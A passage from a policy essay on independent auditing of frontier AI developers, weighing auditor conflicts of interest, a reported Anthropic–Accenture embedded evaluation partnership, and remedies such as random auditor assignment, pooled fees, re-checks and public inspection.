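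Scholl doubts that randomly assigning verifiers to clients would fix the plan, because verifiers would no longer compete for clients, and that competition is supposed to make them innovate. This objection seems too strong, because the government could assign more work to verifiers whose findings held up when someone else checked them. Verifiers would then compete on accuracy, which is better than competing on speed.

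### What practising auditors want

Professional auditors have a commercial interest in this debate, because they would sell many of the audits. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. She wants the companies that signed the White House accord to set minimum qualifications for auditors and to require transparent methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent quality reviews. She also wants reports to state what the auditor did and did not examine.

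Desai also argues that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals can do the work alone. An evaluator who can break a misuse classifier may not know how to check whether staff followed a procedure all year, and an accountant who can check that may not know how to test the classifier. She sees progress in a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC that pairs a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

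In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN calls for rules on auditors like himself and argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. A-LIGN sells SOC 2 and ISO 42001 assessments, according to its *Patrick Sullivan* page, so it would benefit if rules drove out cheaper competitors.

Under the accord, a developer could satisfy its promise with either an AAL-1 or an AAL-2 audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that the more thorough AAL-2 audit would cost at least $400,000 more. Customers who saw only that the developer had passed would give it no credit for the extra expense.

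Strict entry rules could also keep out the small technical groups that know most about testing models. Desai says standards must be practical for smaller developers, and the same concern applies to smaller auditors. Regulators could accredit people for particular tasks, such as testing classifiers or sampling records, and let a lead auditor combine their work.

### Anthropic's partnership with Accenture

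Developers could also pay to train more auditors. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. The terms in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) include:

- Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which covers attacks on models to expose flaws, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards.
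- Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations.
- Embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and can follow training, talk to staff and report incidents.
- Anthropic remains responsible for the safety of its models.

Anthropic's embedded evaluation partnership with Accenture is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. In mid-October, METR was still the only evaluator in Anthropic's top tier of access, according to Infobae.

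Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's products. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Accenture's evaluators could hurt their own firm's sales by reporting that Claude was dangerous. The SEC's rules for financial auditors treat a shared interest like this as a threat to independence. Infobae reports that Anthropic considers economic and operational independence a condition for evaluating frontier models.

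On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, said in a published letter that embedded evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture does not appear to meet this condition.

Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly because it considers the work urgent, but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. That would remove only part of the conflict of interest, because Accenture would still profit from Claude's success.

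Anthropic's best defence is the shortage of qualified evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating frontier AI at specialist nonprofits and government institutes. A large consultancy could train many more. Faculty's tests may also be good, even if readers should be careful with its overall verdict. Accenture could reduce the conflict of interest by not tying the evaluators' pay and promotion to its sales of Claude.

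In such a small field, even evaluators without commercial ties face doubts about their independence. The Straits Times reports that critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, doubt that METR is independent because it has links to Anthropic employees and investors. Personal ties are a weaker conflict of interest than a large sales partnership, but readers should still know about them.

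### Comparing the remedies

The table compares six remedies by how they affect the two factors in DeAngelo's formula.

| Remedy | Finding problems | Reporting problems |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Little direct effect | Developers cannot pick a lenient auditor |
| Pooled fees | Auditors can afford proper tests | Developers cannot cut an auditor's pay |
| Re-checks | Auditors risk being caught if they skip tests | Auditors risk being caught if they report falsely |
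| Auditor liability | Careless work becomes expensive | Silence becomes expensive |
| Public inspection of auditors | Inspectors notice missing tests | Inspectors notice conclusions that don't follow from the evidence |
| List of what was not tested | No direct effect | Auditors can admit gaps without abandoning the whole opinion |

Random assignment would remove the conflict of interest that arises when developers choose their own auditors. The lenient verifier in the earlier example earned its extra $5 million because developers preferred it, and it would lose that advantage if they could not choose. But there are so few qualified auditors that two rival developers could be assigned the same one, and both would worry about their secrets. To protect those secrets, auditors could work on the developer's premises under strict confidentiality agreements, as advisers on company mergers sometimes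 do. Assignments should also last longer than a year, as Duflo and colleagues suggested for financial auditors.

Pooled fees would achieve little unless auditors were also assigned to developers, because a developer could still choose the most lenient auditor and let the pool pay. Pooling would help mainly by funding enough audit work. The money exists, since Anthropic's share of the Accenture investment averages at least $200 million a year, enough for up to 200 AAL-2 audits at the lowest cost estimate.

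*Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests that insurers could pay for audits, since they need accurate estimates of risk. This is promising for ordinary accidents, but an insurer whose policy pays out at most $500 million has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $1 trillion.

Re-checks can expose a bad audit before anyone is hurt. A second team could repeat 20% of the auditor's tests, as the colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. It would need a stored copy of the audited model and its safeguards, because the developer might change both within weeks. Re-checks work best for facts, such as how many harmful requests a classifier blocked. A second team could only offer another opinion on whether a safety framework is strict enough.

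Liability is the weakest remedy for catastrophes. An auditor with $50 million cannot compensate the victims of a $1 billion disaster, and raising the damages would not deter it further. The threat of liability could also drive good auditors out of a market that has too few. Compulsory insurance would help a little, because an insurer would want to look at the auditor's work before issuing a policy.

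*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes public inspection of auditors by a nonprofit body modelled on the PCAOB. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. An auditor can leave a problem out of the audit files, so an AI inspectorate should also have the power to re-check the developer's systems.

The evidence is strongest for combining random assignment of auditors, central payment and re-checks, because the Gujarat experiment tested them as a package. Lawmakers should adopt all three if they can. If developers insist on choosing their auditors, re-checks become even more important, because they would be the main way to catch a lenient auditor early.

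A list of what the auditor did not test would help readers and take very little extra work, though it would not make a dishonest auditor honest. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that reports state every exclusion and the reason for it, including any refusal of access. For example, an auditor might write that she did not examine internal models because the developer would not let her. If the developer had no good reason for refusing, she should count the refusal against the developer.

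A list of what the auditor could not test could show attackers where to look, and auditors could pad it with so many standard warnings that nobody would read it. To reduce both risks, the auditor could give the full list to the board and the regulator and publish only the gaps that might change her conclusion. Developers and auditors can do this without a new law by writing it into their next contract.
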